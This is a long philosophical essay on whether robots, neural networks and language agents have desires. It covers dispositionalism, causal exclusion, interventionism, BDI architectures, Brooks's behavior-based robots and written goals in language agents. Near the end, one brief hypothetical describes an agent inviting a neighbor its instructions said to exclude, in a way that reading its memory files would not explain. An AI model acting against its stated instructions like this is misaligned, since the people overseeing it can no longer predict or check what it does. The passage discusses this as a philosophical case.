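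Block argued that the trick could work for a whole robot. If its eyes delivered pictures made of black and white dots, it could receive only finitely many series of pictures in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for each series. Such a robot could do whatever the father would do for his daughter's education. If the machine that talks like Aunt Bertha has no thoughts, it is hard to see why we should think this robot wants the girl to do well.

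Nobody could build either machine. Block cited an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, and arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be possible in principle.

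A better reply for Schwitzgebel is that the lookup robot has only the father's behavioral dispositions. Unless it also feels anxious about the exams and pleased about the results, it lacks a large part of the profile. If it did have all the right experiences and thoughts, Schwitzgebel would have to say that it wanted the girl to succeed, however it worked inside. The comparison with a toaster makes this seem harder to accept than it is, because we find it hard to imagine a list feeling anything. Those who define desire by behavior alone cannot give the reply about feelings, but they could turn to *Behaviorism and psychologism*, in which Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processing, shows it to be unintelligent.

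Even if Block is right, his argument doesn't show that a desire requires an explicit goal. He thought it would be chauvinistic to deny intelligence to Martians just because their minds worked differently from ours, and claimed only that at least one way of producing behavior rules out intelligence. Someone could accept that a lookup table has no desires and still think a bundle of dispositions can amount to a desire, provided it isn't a recording of someone else's decisions. The limits of real machines also show in their behavior sooner than those of Block's machine. The cue-following delivery robot is a little like a very short lookup table, and it will get lost as soon as someone repaints the green counter.

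### Wanting coffee and wanting to sleep

People often want incompatible things. *Desires and dispositions* (Ashwell, 2009) gives the example of someone who wants coffee for the taste but also wants to go without it so they can sleep. If desires consist of dispositions, this person seems to be disposed both to accept a cup and to refuse it. On the simplest account of dispositions, they would do both if offered a cup, which is impossible.

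Ashwell's solution is that something can mask a disposition, or keep it from showing, as packing material masks a glass's fragility. Many philosophers think only something outside an object can mask its dispositions, and that if the glass itself prevented the breakage, it wouldn't be fragile. In *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010), Ashwell argues that masks can be internal too. A berry with poisonous flesh and an indigestible skin is still poisonous, though anyone could swallow it whole without harm. In the same way, the desire to sleep could mask the disposition to drink coffee without removing it.

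In *Conflicts of Desire*, Ashwell argues that a person's behavioral dispositions can conflict, as the experience of feeling torn suggests, and treats dispositions as the basic properties out of which a mind is built. Functionalists generally assume instead that a person's mental states together produce one consistent set of dispositions. But Ashwell's approach may count too many things as desires. Suppose a robot has a rule that would send it to the laundry and another built-in rule that always cancels the first. If a disposition can persist while something inside the robot blocks it (an "internal mask"), the robot may be disposed to go to the laundry even though it never will. A dispositionalist can answer that a desire requires a whole profile of dispositions, and that this robot has only one permanently blocked tendency.

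Schwitzgebel treats some conflicts differently. A dieter in front of a chocolate cake feels the urge to eat it, looks away, and sincerely says that they want to refrain. Schwitzgebel suggests that the dieter may have one mixed set of dispositions that doesn't fit either desire neatly, rather than two opposed desires, just as someone can be outgoing in some ways and shy in others. Ashwell's description seems better for the coffee drinker, who wants both things without reservation and would be sorry to miss either. Schwitzgebel's fits people whose wants shift with the situation, so that there may be no definite answer to what they want.

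### Cases with no definite answer

Alfred, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, owes his career partly to an older manager, Bertie, who was later forced out of the company. Alfred sincerely tells his wife that he is grateful. He would react gratefully if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but would resent him if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and thinks that once we have described how Alfred would react in each situation, there is nothing left to find out. If we picture the mind as containing a belief box and a desire box, though, it seems we could still ask what is really written in Alfred's.

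Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject both the appeal to stereotypes and the claim that this appeal gives dispositionalism an advantage with in-between cases. A representationalist could say that Alfred has a grateful representation and a resentful one, and that different situations activate them. This might be true, and it would help explain why Alfred's reactions are divided. But we still wouldn't know whether Alfred is grateful on the whole, so both sides have to accept some vagueness.

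A more serious worry is that stereotypes come from popular opinion, which may be confused. Schwitzgebel agrees that it probably is, but argued in 2012 that science had no better categories for what we care about when we ascribe attitudes. People already adjust the stereotypes to suit the creature. They accept that a dog can want its bone without saying so, because they don't expect dogs to talk. For a machine, we would have to decide which parts of the profile it could lack and still count as wanting something.

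### Behavior without known experience

Experience is the part of the dispositional profile that is most in doubt for machines. Schwitzgebel thinks that an entity without conscious experience could be at best an in-between case of a believer, however much it behaved like one. But people will need to talk about what robots are likely to do long before they agree on whether robots feel anything. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests the term "belief*" for a state with the behavioral part of the profile, together with whatever thinking we can define in terms of behavior. A nursing robot believes* that the pills are in the second drawer if it goes there at pill time, tells others that they are there, and starts a search when it finds the drawer empty. Schwitzgebel expects that people will soon drop the asterisk and just say "believes".

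The same approach works for desire. A machine would want* an end if it pursued that end by different means as conditions changed, returned to it after interruptions, planned for it and dropped other aims that got in its way. This standard is demanding because the machine must do these things reliably. Schwitzgebel reported in early 2025 that ChatGPT 4.5, asked whether waffles were better than eggs, sometimes favored one, sometimes favored the other, and sometimes wouldn't choose unless pressed. That model had no stable preference between the two, whatever its internal states, though later models may well differ.

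The two delivery robots differ by this standard. If someone closes a corridor, the planner can find another way to the pharmacy, as long as its map shows one. The cue-follower can get around a trolley, but if the closure keeps it from its cues, it cannot work out another route. It falls short of wanting* to reach the pharmacy because its dispositions fail too easily, not because it lacks a destination mark. A robot with a much larger set of dispositions, which kept leading it to the pharmacy through closures, repainting and a move to another building, could qualify without such a mark. On a purely behavioral account, that robot would fully want to get there. On Schwitzgebel's account, it would at best partly want to if it felt nothing, and someone unsure whether it felt anything should be equally unsure whether it fully had the desire.

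## Can a desire made of many dispositions cause behavior?

We might naturally explain why a father checks his daughter's homework by saying that he wants her to do well in school. But if wanting this is just being disposed to do things like checking her homework, the explanation seems to amount to "he checks it because he is disposed to check it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this worry with Molière's joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep.

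The joke doesn't show that dispositions cause nothing. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is just as trivial, but something did cause the fire. Explanations by dispositions also give us some information. If a glass broke because it was fragile, the explanation is the glass's weakness, not an unusually hard blow. "He wants her to do well" is more informative, because it connects the homework checks with other things the father will do. We can expect him to pay for a tutor if she falls behind, which we couldn't expect of a man who checks homework only because his wife insists.

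A harder problem is that whatever underlies a disposition seems to do all the causing.

### The argument that dispositions do nothing

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson set out this problem in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). They argue that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and is causally impotent. A causal basis, in their sense, is the property or complex of properties that, together with the stimulus, is enough to bring about the disposition's manifestation.

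1. Suppose the laws of nature leave nothing to chance. If a blow breaks the glass, then something about the glass was enough, together with the blow, to make it break. Say this was the weak bonding between its molecules.
2. Fragility is not the same property as weak bonding. Other things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure, and one property can't be identical to two different ones.
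3. Since the weak bonding and the blow were enough to break the glass, no other property of the glass had anything left to do.
4. Fragility is one of those other properties, so it didn't help to break the glass.

Prior and Jackson concluded that fragility is a second-order property, the property of having some property that makes a thing break when struck. Role functionalists say that pain is a second-order property too. If desires are dispositions, the same applies to them. Suppose a trained robot tends to head for the pharmacy because of millions of weights. On this view, the weights cause its wheels to turn, and its desire to reach the pharmacy has no effect.

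The first thesis, however, supports the view that desires have something to do with what goes on inside us. Gilbert Ryle had treated claims about dispositions only as predictions of what would happen in hypothetical circumstances. On that view, when we ascribe a desire to someone, we don't describe their inner states. Petersson (1999) objects that when we call something fragile, we are already making a claim about its inner nature. Ascribing a desire would likewise be a claim about someone's inner nature, though without specifying what that nature is.

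Representationalists face the same difficulty. The planner stores its destination mark as electrical charges in a memory chip. The charges are enough to produce each turn, so the fact that they mark a destination seems causally irrelevant. *Superproportionality and mind-body relations* (Yablo, 2001) describes two threats to mental causes, one from lower-level states such as neural ones and one from intrinsic states such as the form of a symbol. The second threat applies directly to explicit goals, because the planner would make the same turns if its mark had the same form but stood for nothing. Fodor's claim that desires act in virtue of their contents therefore needs a defense too.

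### Is the disposition just its basis?

David Armstrong rejected the second step. He argued that a disposition is by definition whatever plays a certain causal role, and that the basis plays that role, so the disposition is the basis. In this glass, fragility is weak bonding. If something else had played the role, fragility would have been that instead. On this view, a desire that rests on a million weights is the arrangement of those weights, and it causes whatever the arrangement causes.

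The drawback is that two robots with different weights would have different properties even if both wanted to reach the pharmacy, and we were looking for a word for what they share. Stephen Mumford tried to avoid this problem by identifying only instances of the properties. On his view, this glass's fragility is its weak bonding, although fragility in general isn't weak bonding. Prior objected that it is unclear how a single instance could belong to two different properties.

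If we identify a desire with an arrangement of weights, we still don't know which aspects of the arrangement sent the robot to the pharmacy. Many of the same weights also help it see and keep its balance.

Jonathan Schaffer objects to the third step, which assumes that an effect can't have two sufficient causes at once. He thinks this happens all the time. When a big round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock would have been enough to break it. Perhaps, then, a disposition and its basis can both be causes, though a disposition isn't a separate part of its basis the way half a rock is part of a rock.

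### Finding the right level

Jackson, later writing with Philip Pettit, still held that only the basis produces the effect, but they said that a higher-level property can be causally relevant by ensuring that some property that produces the effect is present. They called this a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that suitable electrical events occur without being one of them. Suppose a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule struck the glass at a weak point, but if it had missed, another would soon have hit, so the temperature explains the crack better than that molecule's history does.

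A desire spread over millions of weights would explain behavior in the same way. The robot would still have gone to the pharmacy if training had ended with slightly different weights. Saying "it wanted to get there" conveys this, while listing the weights doesn't. But an effect can stay the same when the details of a disposition's basis change, even if the disposition has nothing to do with the effect. For example, a parked robot dents the carpet whichever weights realize its desire, though the desire is irrelevant to the dent.

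Under Yablo's principle of proportionality, a cause should contain enough detail to make the difference, and no more. *Proportionality* (2021) recounts an example in which Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo holds that the target's being red caused her to peck and that its being scarlet did not, since any other shade of red would have done as well. By this standard, the exact values of a robot's weights are too specific, like scarlet. The principle also rules out the robot's desire as a cause of the dent, because the dent would still be there without the desire.

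Proportionality doesn't always favor the desire, though. The cue-follower turns left at the fire extinguisher, and it would still do so if an engineer rewrote all its other rules so that it ended up in the laundry. So the rule about extinguishers is the proportional cause of that turn, and the bundle of dispositions is at best the cause of the robot's arrival. In the planner, the mark on the map is a good candidate for the cause of both the turn and the arrival.

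*Determination and mental causation* (1997) rejects Yablo's solution because it depends on physical states being specific versions of mental ones, as scarlet is a specific version of red. The paper argues that physical and mental states are not related in that way on dispositional theories of the mind. We might drop that part of Yablo's account and keep only the question of what Sophie would have done if the target had been crimson or blue, which would take an experiment to answer.

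### What would changing the desire do?

The philosopher James Woodward is the best-known defender of interventionism, the view that one thing causes another if we could change the second by manipulating the first. The manipulation must affect the second only through the first. If people given a pill recover only because the doctor is kind while handing it over, the pill isn't the cause.

Dispositions seem to fail this test because they supervene on their bases, meaning that a disposition can't differ unless its basis does. Any change to a robot's desire also changes its weights, which might seem to affect the outcome by another route. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, argues that we shouldn't require the lower level to stay fixed while we change the upper one, since no upper-level property could pass. The requirement is like testing whether a parcel's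 weight tips the scales by changing its weight while keeping the weight of everything in it the same. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, had already proposed dropping this requirement, so that a property can be a cause even if it supervenes on others and isn't identical to them.

Critics reply that if every manipulation changes both levels, we can't use the test to determine which level caused the behavior. The dispute continues. Gebharter (2024) asks whether an interventionist account allows for mental causation at all, and examines the assumption that supervenience is strict.

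Interventionists need a further condition that matters a good deal for machines: changing the upper-level property should have much the same effect however we change it. For example, a drug can lower total cholesterol by lowering LDL cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart disease, or by lowering HDL cholesterol, which doesn't. So lowering total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease. Similarly, a robot's desire to reach the pharmacy would be a poor cause if removing it by one set of changes sent the robot to the laundry and removing it by another left its route unchanged.

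Interpretationists can use the same test. Their critics say that desires as Dennett conceives them are abstract objects, which can't cause behavior. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* argues that such desires can have real causal influence even if they aren't states of the brain.

### Networks without separable beliefs

In everyday life we assume that desires cause actions, and that they can do so individually. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) describe Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either there. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether one desire took her there, or the other, or both. She might have gone only to see her assistant, even though she would have gone for the e-mail if her assistant had been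 away.

They call this assumption propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help to cause behavior and other mental states. If a state is functionally discrete, a person can gain or lose it on its own. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

To show what a mind without such states might look like, Ramsey and his coauthors trained a small neural network, Network A, on sixteen propositions. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur," and six were false, such as "Fish have legs." They coded each as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit, which had to give more than 0.9 for a true proposition and less than 0.1 for a false one.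 It learned all sixteen and also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales," neither of which it had been trained on.

Nothing in Network A corresponds to the proposition that dogs have fur. Each weight helps to store many propositions, and the network uses many weights for every answer. The authors think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur played a part when the network judged that cats have paws. They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs." B's weights differed from A's throughout, and they could not identify any part of the difference as the belief about fish. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they trained B separately instead of teaching A one more fact, so some of the differences may have had nothing to do with fish.

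They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, and the networks describe thinking itself and not merely the machinery underneath it, then there are no beliefs or desires. Science would have shown this just as it showed that there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether human memory works this way, and pointed out that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd could treat it as an argument against such networks.

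### Do desires have to be separable?

A dispositionalist can deny that desires require discrete states. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is an exact answer to which desire sent Cynthia to the fridge, and the same could be true of Alice. Often, though, there will be a rough answer. If a colleague phones while Alice is on her way and says that the assistant has gone home, she may turn back, or she may shrug and walk on. That difference in her dispositions is most of what we want to know when we ask why she went. But Ramsey and his coauthors would expect a discrete state to explain the difference, and dispositionalists need another explanation.

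The philosopher Martin Davies offered a way for states to be separable without being written down anywhere. He built on Gareth Evans's example of a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately and has a hundred dispositions. Another has twenty, one for each word. Both understand the same sentences, but in the second speaker a single state helps cause the understanding of all ten sentences containing a particular name, so damage to that state would spoil all ten. For Davies, tacitly knowing what the name means consists in having such a common cause, and doesn't require an inner sentence that states the meaning.

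For desire, a case between the two delivery robots would be a cue-follower with a switch that turns on all its rules together. The switch is a common cause of every turn the robot makes on its way to the pharmacy, and an engineer could find it and flip it. But like the power button, it doesn't represent the pharmacy. So a separable cause of goal-directed behavior isn't always an explicit goal.

Others looked for separable states in a network's activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur," its four hidden units take on a particular combination of values, and one could say that this combination is the belief. Ramsey and his coauthors replied that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but an activation pattern exists only while the network processes the relevant input, and a network has only one overall pattern at a time. They also considered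 whether the belief could be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but objected that such dispositions can't be separated in a network like theirs.

The point about duration is less damaging for desire, because a goal that guides a delivery needs to last only as long as the delivery. Having one overall pattern also doesn't rule out having several goals at once, since a large network can have different features present in the same pattern. Ramsey and his coauthors conceded that a hidden system of discrete states was possible and would seriously undermine their argument, but thought their critics had to show it was likely. Researchers can now look for such states by activation patching, which nobody did with Network A.

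### A thousand small weights

Suppose a trained robot at a junction turns left if its score for "left" is higher than its score for "right". A thousand connections each add 0.01 to the left score, for a total of 10. The rest of the network gives "right" a score of 4, so the robot turns left.

Together, the thousand connections affect which way the robot turns, but an engineer who tested them one at a time would miss this. Removing any one lowers the left score only to 9.99, and the robot still turns left. Removing 599 lowers it to 4.01, and the robot still turns left, but removing 601 lowers it to 3.99, and the robot turns right.

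The total makes the difference, and it meets the interventionist's conditions well. The robot turns right whichever 601 connections the engineer removes. It would also turn right if the engineer shrank all thousand to 39 percent of their strength, or left them alone and subtracted 7 from the score. If the engineer removed all of them and added 10 to the score by some other means, the robot would turn left again. The exact set of weights, by contrast, is a cause only in the way that scarlet is. Any 401 of them would have been enough, and there are more than 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 401 from a thousand, so it would be odd to insist that one such set was the real cause and the others contributed nothing.

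Each individual weight helps cause the behavior. It contributes a thousandth of the total, and at a junction where "right" scored 9.995, removing any one weight would change the turn.

A careful engineer would also remove 601 equally strong connections elsewhere in the network. If the robot turned right after that too, the first turn might only have been an effect of damage. Real networks are harder to test than this one because their weights don't simply add up. For example, two connections may each compensate for the loss of the other, so engineers have to remove connections in groups as well as one at a time.

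This would show only that a tendency to turn left has a cause. The left score is a distinguishable state that an engineer can adjust, but it represents a turn, not the pharmacy. To find out what makes the robot end up at the pharmacy, the engineer has to try to redirect the whole journey. If a single change, made once, sends the robot to the laundry from any starting point, including in corridors it has never used, and it still avoids trolleys as before, that would suggest one state behind all the turns, quite possibly an explicit goal. If the engineer instead has to alter a different thousand weights for each junction, the robot has a disposition bundle. Changing all those tendencies together would still change where the parcel ended up, so the bundle would be a cause of the delivery.

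## What did robots with and without explicit goals show?

In the 1980s and 1990s, some engineers built machines that stored their goals explicitly, while others deliberately built robots that stored none. Both groups wanted working machines and had little interest in theories of desire, but their results show what an explicit goal is useful for and how much a robot can do without one.

### Programs that store their intentions

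In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that beliefs and desires alone can't explain planning. People also have intentions, which settle what they are going to do, so they don't have to deliberate all the time. Someone might want both to see a film tonight and to finish a report. Once she intends to finish the report, she stops weighing the film against it and starts thinking about when to begin. She might reconsider if a friend fell ill, but not every time she walked past a cinema.

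Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures apply this idea to software. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff did much to develop them in the 1990s, and applications included diagnosing faults on the space shuttle and sequencing the aircraft landing at Sydney airport. A BDI program separately records its beliefs, the outcomes it has reason to bring about (its desires), and the plans it has committed to (its intentions). Its desires and intentions are both explicit goals, but the program is committed only to its intentions.

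Suppose the planner, the hospital delivery robot with a destination mark on its map, now runs a BDI program. It is taking a parcel to the pharmacy when the laundry asks for a pickup. One cycle of the program would go roughly like this:

1. It updates its beliefs, recording the laundry's request and the fact that the east corridor is closed.
2. It generates options. It could take the west corridor, go to the laundry, or recharge its battery.
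3. It filters these options by its existing intentions. Going to the laundry would make the parcel late, so it drops that option without working out how useful the trip would be.
4. It weighs the remaining options and commits to the west corridor.
5. It takes the next step of its plan.
6. It checks whether to reconsider. If the parcel has arrived or the pharmacy has shut for the day, it drops the intention. Otherwise it can carry on, or stop and weigh its options again.

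The filter can have an override, so that the robot would still respond to an urgent call for blood from the operating theater.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by moving tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time deliberating, but cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast.

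Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the experiment in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could earn extra points by matching tiles to holes. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, so Pollack did not find the reversal that Kinny and Georgeff had. The advantage was clearest at a moderate rate of change, where the t-statistic, which compares the gap with the scatter in the scores, was 7.0. It was only 1.1 in the slowest world and 0.7 in the fastest, too small to rule out chance. Pollack explained that agents in a slow world have time to deliberate anyway, while an agent in a fast world completes so few tasks that it loses more by ignoring a new opportunity.

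These experiments show that sticking to a goal can help an agent. They don't show that a machine must store a goal to stick to it, because every agent in them stored one. They also show that storing a goal doesn't determine how firmly an agent will pursue it. A bold agent and a cautious one could store the same hole as their target and differ only in how readily they reconsider it. That readiness is a disposition of the program and needn't appear in the stored goal.

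### Robots built in layers

Planning was also slow. *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* recounts how researchers proved that the standard approach, searching through possible sequences of actions, was intractable without major changes. This led some of them to design robots that react to their surroundings instead.

The best known of these researchers was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks argued that a robot could behave intelligently with "no explicit representation of either the world or the intentions of the system" (quoted in Spitzer 2016, *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*). He thought a robot doesn't need a detailed model of the room if it can keep looking at the room itself, which is always up to date.

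Brooks's subsumption architecture consists of layers that each connect sensors to motors. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how it worked in a robot called Allen. Allen's lowest layer treated each sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it, with nearer objects pushing harder, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stopped Allen if something was right in front of it. The next layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the pushes, so Allen wandered around without hitting anything. The top layer looked for distant places and steered toward them. The engineers could add each layer without rewriting the ones below, because a new layer could take control by blocking or replacing messages on an existing wire.

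### Where was Herbert's desire for cans?

Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around the offices at MIT and took soda cans from people's desks. Its builder, Jonathan Connell, controlled it with more than 40 independent behaviors running on 24 small processors, according to the summary of his report *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*.

Herbert's most basic behaviors used 30 infrared sensors to avoid obstacles and follow walls, which took the robot from office to office whether or not there were cans in them.

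Another part of the system, the can finder, used a laser to measure the distance to objects up to about 12 feet in front of Herbert. When it detected a shape like a soda can, it turned and drove Herbert until the robot's arm was lined up with the can.

The arm's behaviors monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped, without a signal from the can finder that there was a can. *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) describes 15 of these behaviors, which used sensors on the arm to search for an object and retrieve it. They brought the hand down with a finger on each side of the can.

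The hand had its own reflex, which closed the fingers whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. When the hand closed, the arm pulled back. Other behaviors then used a compass and the proximity sensors to take the can home.

Each of these behaviors read the sensors and issued commands, and a fixed network determined which commands reached the motors. The behaviors sent each other no messages, and one affected another only by changing something the other could sense. For example, the can finder set off the arm by stopping the wheels.

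Herbert had a disposition bundle and no explicit goal, because its can collecting was the combined result of several behaviors. The most obvious candidate for a desire for cans was the can finder, a separate part of the robot that responded to cans and helped steer. But the can finder only registered cans in view. While Herbert was following an empty corridor, nothing in it represented a can, and nothing in it ever represented having collected one. Herbert would still have taken a can that someone put between its fingers if an engineer had removed the can finder. If the engineer had removed the grasp reflex instead, Herbert would have kept driving up to cans without ever picking one up.

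A representationalist should therefore say that Herbert didn't want cans. A dispositionalist has to ask how well its dispositions fit the pattern of wanting them. Herbert coped with many kinds of cluttered desks and could start again after an interruption, as we would expect of something that wanted cans. Brooks reports that a person could also hand it a can, because the hand would close and the arm would pull back no matter how the can got there. But the beam between the fingers responded to a marker pen just as it did to a can, so Herbert would presumably have grasped a pen just as readily, whereas someone who wanted a can would put the pen down. Herbert's dispositions fit the pattern only as long as people didn't offer it other things.

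### The objection from many desires

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, accepted that robots like these could do a surprising amount, but doubted that the approach would extend from insects to people. It works when the robot's surroundings contain enough cues to show what to do next, and when a wrong move does no lasting harm. A jigsaw puzzle is like this, since a player can tell from the shapes whether a piece fits and never has to plan ahead. Making tea for guests does take planning, because the host can't tell just by looking at the kettle how many people are coming, how many cups to put out, or how to arrange the tray so that it survives the walk to the parlor.

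Kirsh objected that a robot without representations would follow what he called the refrigerator model of desire. It opens the refrigerator, looks inside, and lets the food it sees and its current hunger and thirst determine what it takes. The advantage is that it needn't decide beforehand what it wants. But suppose someone can either have a dull breakfast now or accept a voucher for a five-course lunch. They may care about taste, comfort and their diet as well as hunger, and no simple ranking of these will give the right answer every time. To choose well, they have to compare outcomes that aren't in front of them, such as the lunch, and Kirsh argued that this requires representing those outcomes.

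A control system that recognizes a soda can by a streak of red would be little help in picking up a coffee cup. To give Herbert a new target, its engineers would have had to find out which behaviors depended on features of cans, whereas the planner needs only a new destination mark.

Kirsh's argument is about what a system needs to manage many desires, and it leaves open whether a system could have one or two simple desires without representing anything. It also concerns robots that people design by hand. Training might produce a much larger and more flexible set of dispositions than any engineer could write, or it might produce represented goals that nobody programmed. Kirsh allowed that a system could have concepts even if no part of it were recognizably a symbol.

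When critics said his robots couldn't do much, Brooks reasonably replied that it was unfair to dismiss them for tasks they couldn't yet do, just as it would be unfair to say elephants have no intelligence worth studying because they can't play chess. He also argued that evolution took far longer to produce movement and perception than language and reasoning, which suggested that reasoning was the easier part once the rest was in place. But this was a prediction, and Brooks admitted that he didn't yet know how to make more than about a dozen behavior-producing modules work together productively. Kirsh's point about competing desires concerned this same difficulty.

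Brooks also thought people had misread his position on representation. A historical survey that borrows his paper's title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later clarification that he rejected explicit representations of goals but allowed partial models of the world. Spitzer goes further and argues that any system that obtains and uses information about its surroundings must have representations, even if they are only tacit. Herbert had representations in that broad sense, but a tacit representation built into how a robot reacts to a can is not an explicit goal.

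Toto, a robot from Brooks's own laboratory, is harder to reconcile with his rejection of explicit goals. Whenever Toto recognized a new landmark, it assigned one of a set of identical behaviors to mark that place, and it linked the markers of neighboring landmarks. A person could press a button to send Toto to one of these places. Activation then spread through the links from that place's marker, and at each landmark it determined where the robot went next. No part of Toto held a complete route, but the destination's marker was distinguishable from the others, stood for a particular place, and guided the robot there, so it was an explicit goal.

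### Robots that combined the designs

Brooks called the two approaches somewhat complementary. Traditional AI had shown sophisticated reasoning in very simple worlds, while his robots did simple things reliably in messy ones. Many later designers combined the two, often in three layers. Fast reflexes at the bottom keep the robot from hitting things, a middle layer runs routines such as going through a doorway, and a planner at the top works out which routines will achieve a stored goal.

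Each part does something the others can't. If a trolley comes around the corner, a hospital robot has to stop before a planner could finish comparing routes. But no reflex will get the robot to the pharmacy before it closes at five, since nothing in the corridor shows the closing time. Kirsh made the same distinction about his drive home, which he did on autopilot except at a few junctions where he had to choose a road.

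Such a robot can have an explicit goal for one end but not for another. It may store the goal of reaching the pharmacy and also reliably avoid running people over, though nothing in it represents their safety as a goal. A representationalist would say that it wants to reach the pharmacy but doesn't want to avoid hurting people. That sounds odd, because the robot will abandon a delivery rather than hit someone, so the end it represents isn't its highest priority.

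### Goals written in English

Language agents, which are built around language models, have brought stored goals back in a new form. The agents in Park and colleagues' simulated town resemble BDI programs. Each one records what it observes, and the language model scores these memories for importance, selects the relevant ones and draws general conclusions from them. The model then plans the agent's day and can change the plan in response to events. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, has a written goal that includes "to discover as many diverse things as possible." When it makes a new item, it saves the instructions for making it and can reuse them later as a single step.

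Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like those Park and colleagues built have desires according to almost every theory of desire. Their main example is the agent that planned the Valentine's Day party.

Dispositionalists who don't think desire requires experience can count the agent's use of people's suggestions for the party as part of the pattern of dispositions that constitutes a desire. Interpretationists can point out that the party is almost all that connects the agent's conversations that day. Some philosophers think desires direct attention, and these agents consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new.

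The argument for representationalism is the most striking, because many philosophers expect that theory to be hard for a machine to satisfy. The agent's stored sentences have meanings and affect what it does, as Fodor required of beliefs and desires. He also required that the generalizations of everyday psychology, such as "people try to get what they want", be largely true of beliefs and desires, and the stored sentences meet this condition too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent has a language of thought, which is English.

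They do recognize exceptions. An agent that can't feel anything would have no desires on a theory based on pleasure, and would be at best a borderline case on Schwitzgebel's. Psychofunctionalists, who define desire by the role scientists find it plays in human minds, might object that these agents work too differently from people to have desires.

One objection is that a written goal guides action only if the model is already disposed to follow it. Given the sentence about the party, a network trained only to continue text might add another sentence to the character's description, and one trained to avoid social events might decline. On this view, the sentence is a stimulus, like the blow that breaks a glass, and the desire lies in the network's disposition to respond.

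This is partly right, but it applies to every explicit goal. The planner's destination mark also wouldn't move the robot without a program that steers toward it. Representationalists already require a representation to play the right causal role before it counts as a desire, so they can accept that the party sentence is a desire only as part of the whole agent. A shopping list just reminds someone of a desire, so they still want milk if they lose it. But if an engineer deleted the party sentence, along with every plan and memory that mentions the party, the agent would have no reason left to hold one, because the network's weights don't change during the day and so haven't stored the goal. If the engineer replaced all this text with text about an election campaign, the same network would presumably campaign. The text therefore explains why the agent works toward a party in particular, while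 the network's dispositions explain why it works toward anything the text describes.

The objection is more serious when the network already has tendencies. The planner's program has no preference among destinations, but a language model may have learned to be agreeable, or to avoid certain subjects, before anyone gave it a goal. Suppose the agent invites everyone in town, including a neighbor its description tells it to leave out, because its network tends to avoid seeming rude. Its written goals would be a poor guide to whom it wants at the party, and an engineer who read every file in its memory might never find out why it invited the neighbor.

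## How does the brain realize desires?

Engineers chose whether to give their robots explicit goals, but nobody designed brains. Brains are also the only systems that almost everyone agrees can have desires. If desire requires explicit goals, neuroscientists should be able to find them in the brains of animals that want things. They have looked for signals of how much an animal values something and of what it is trying to reach.

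### Neurons that track the value of juice

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, in monkeys choosing between two juices. They varied the amounts on offer to work out an exchange rate between the juices. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the Orbitofrontal Cortex, and Neuroeconomics* (2007) gives an example. Monkeys generally prefer grape juice to apple juice, but a monkey offered one unit of grape or three of apple might take the grape only half the time. To that monkey, one unit of grape is worth three of apple. If the same rate holds for larger amounts, it should choose two units of grape over five of apple, but not over seven.

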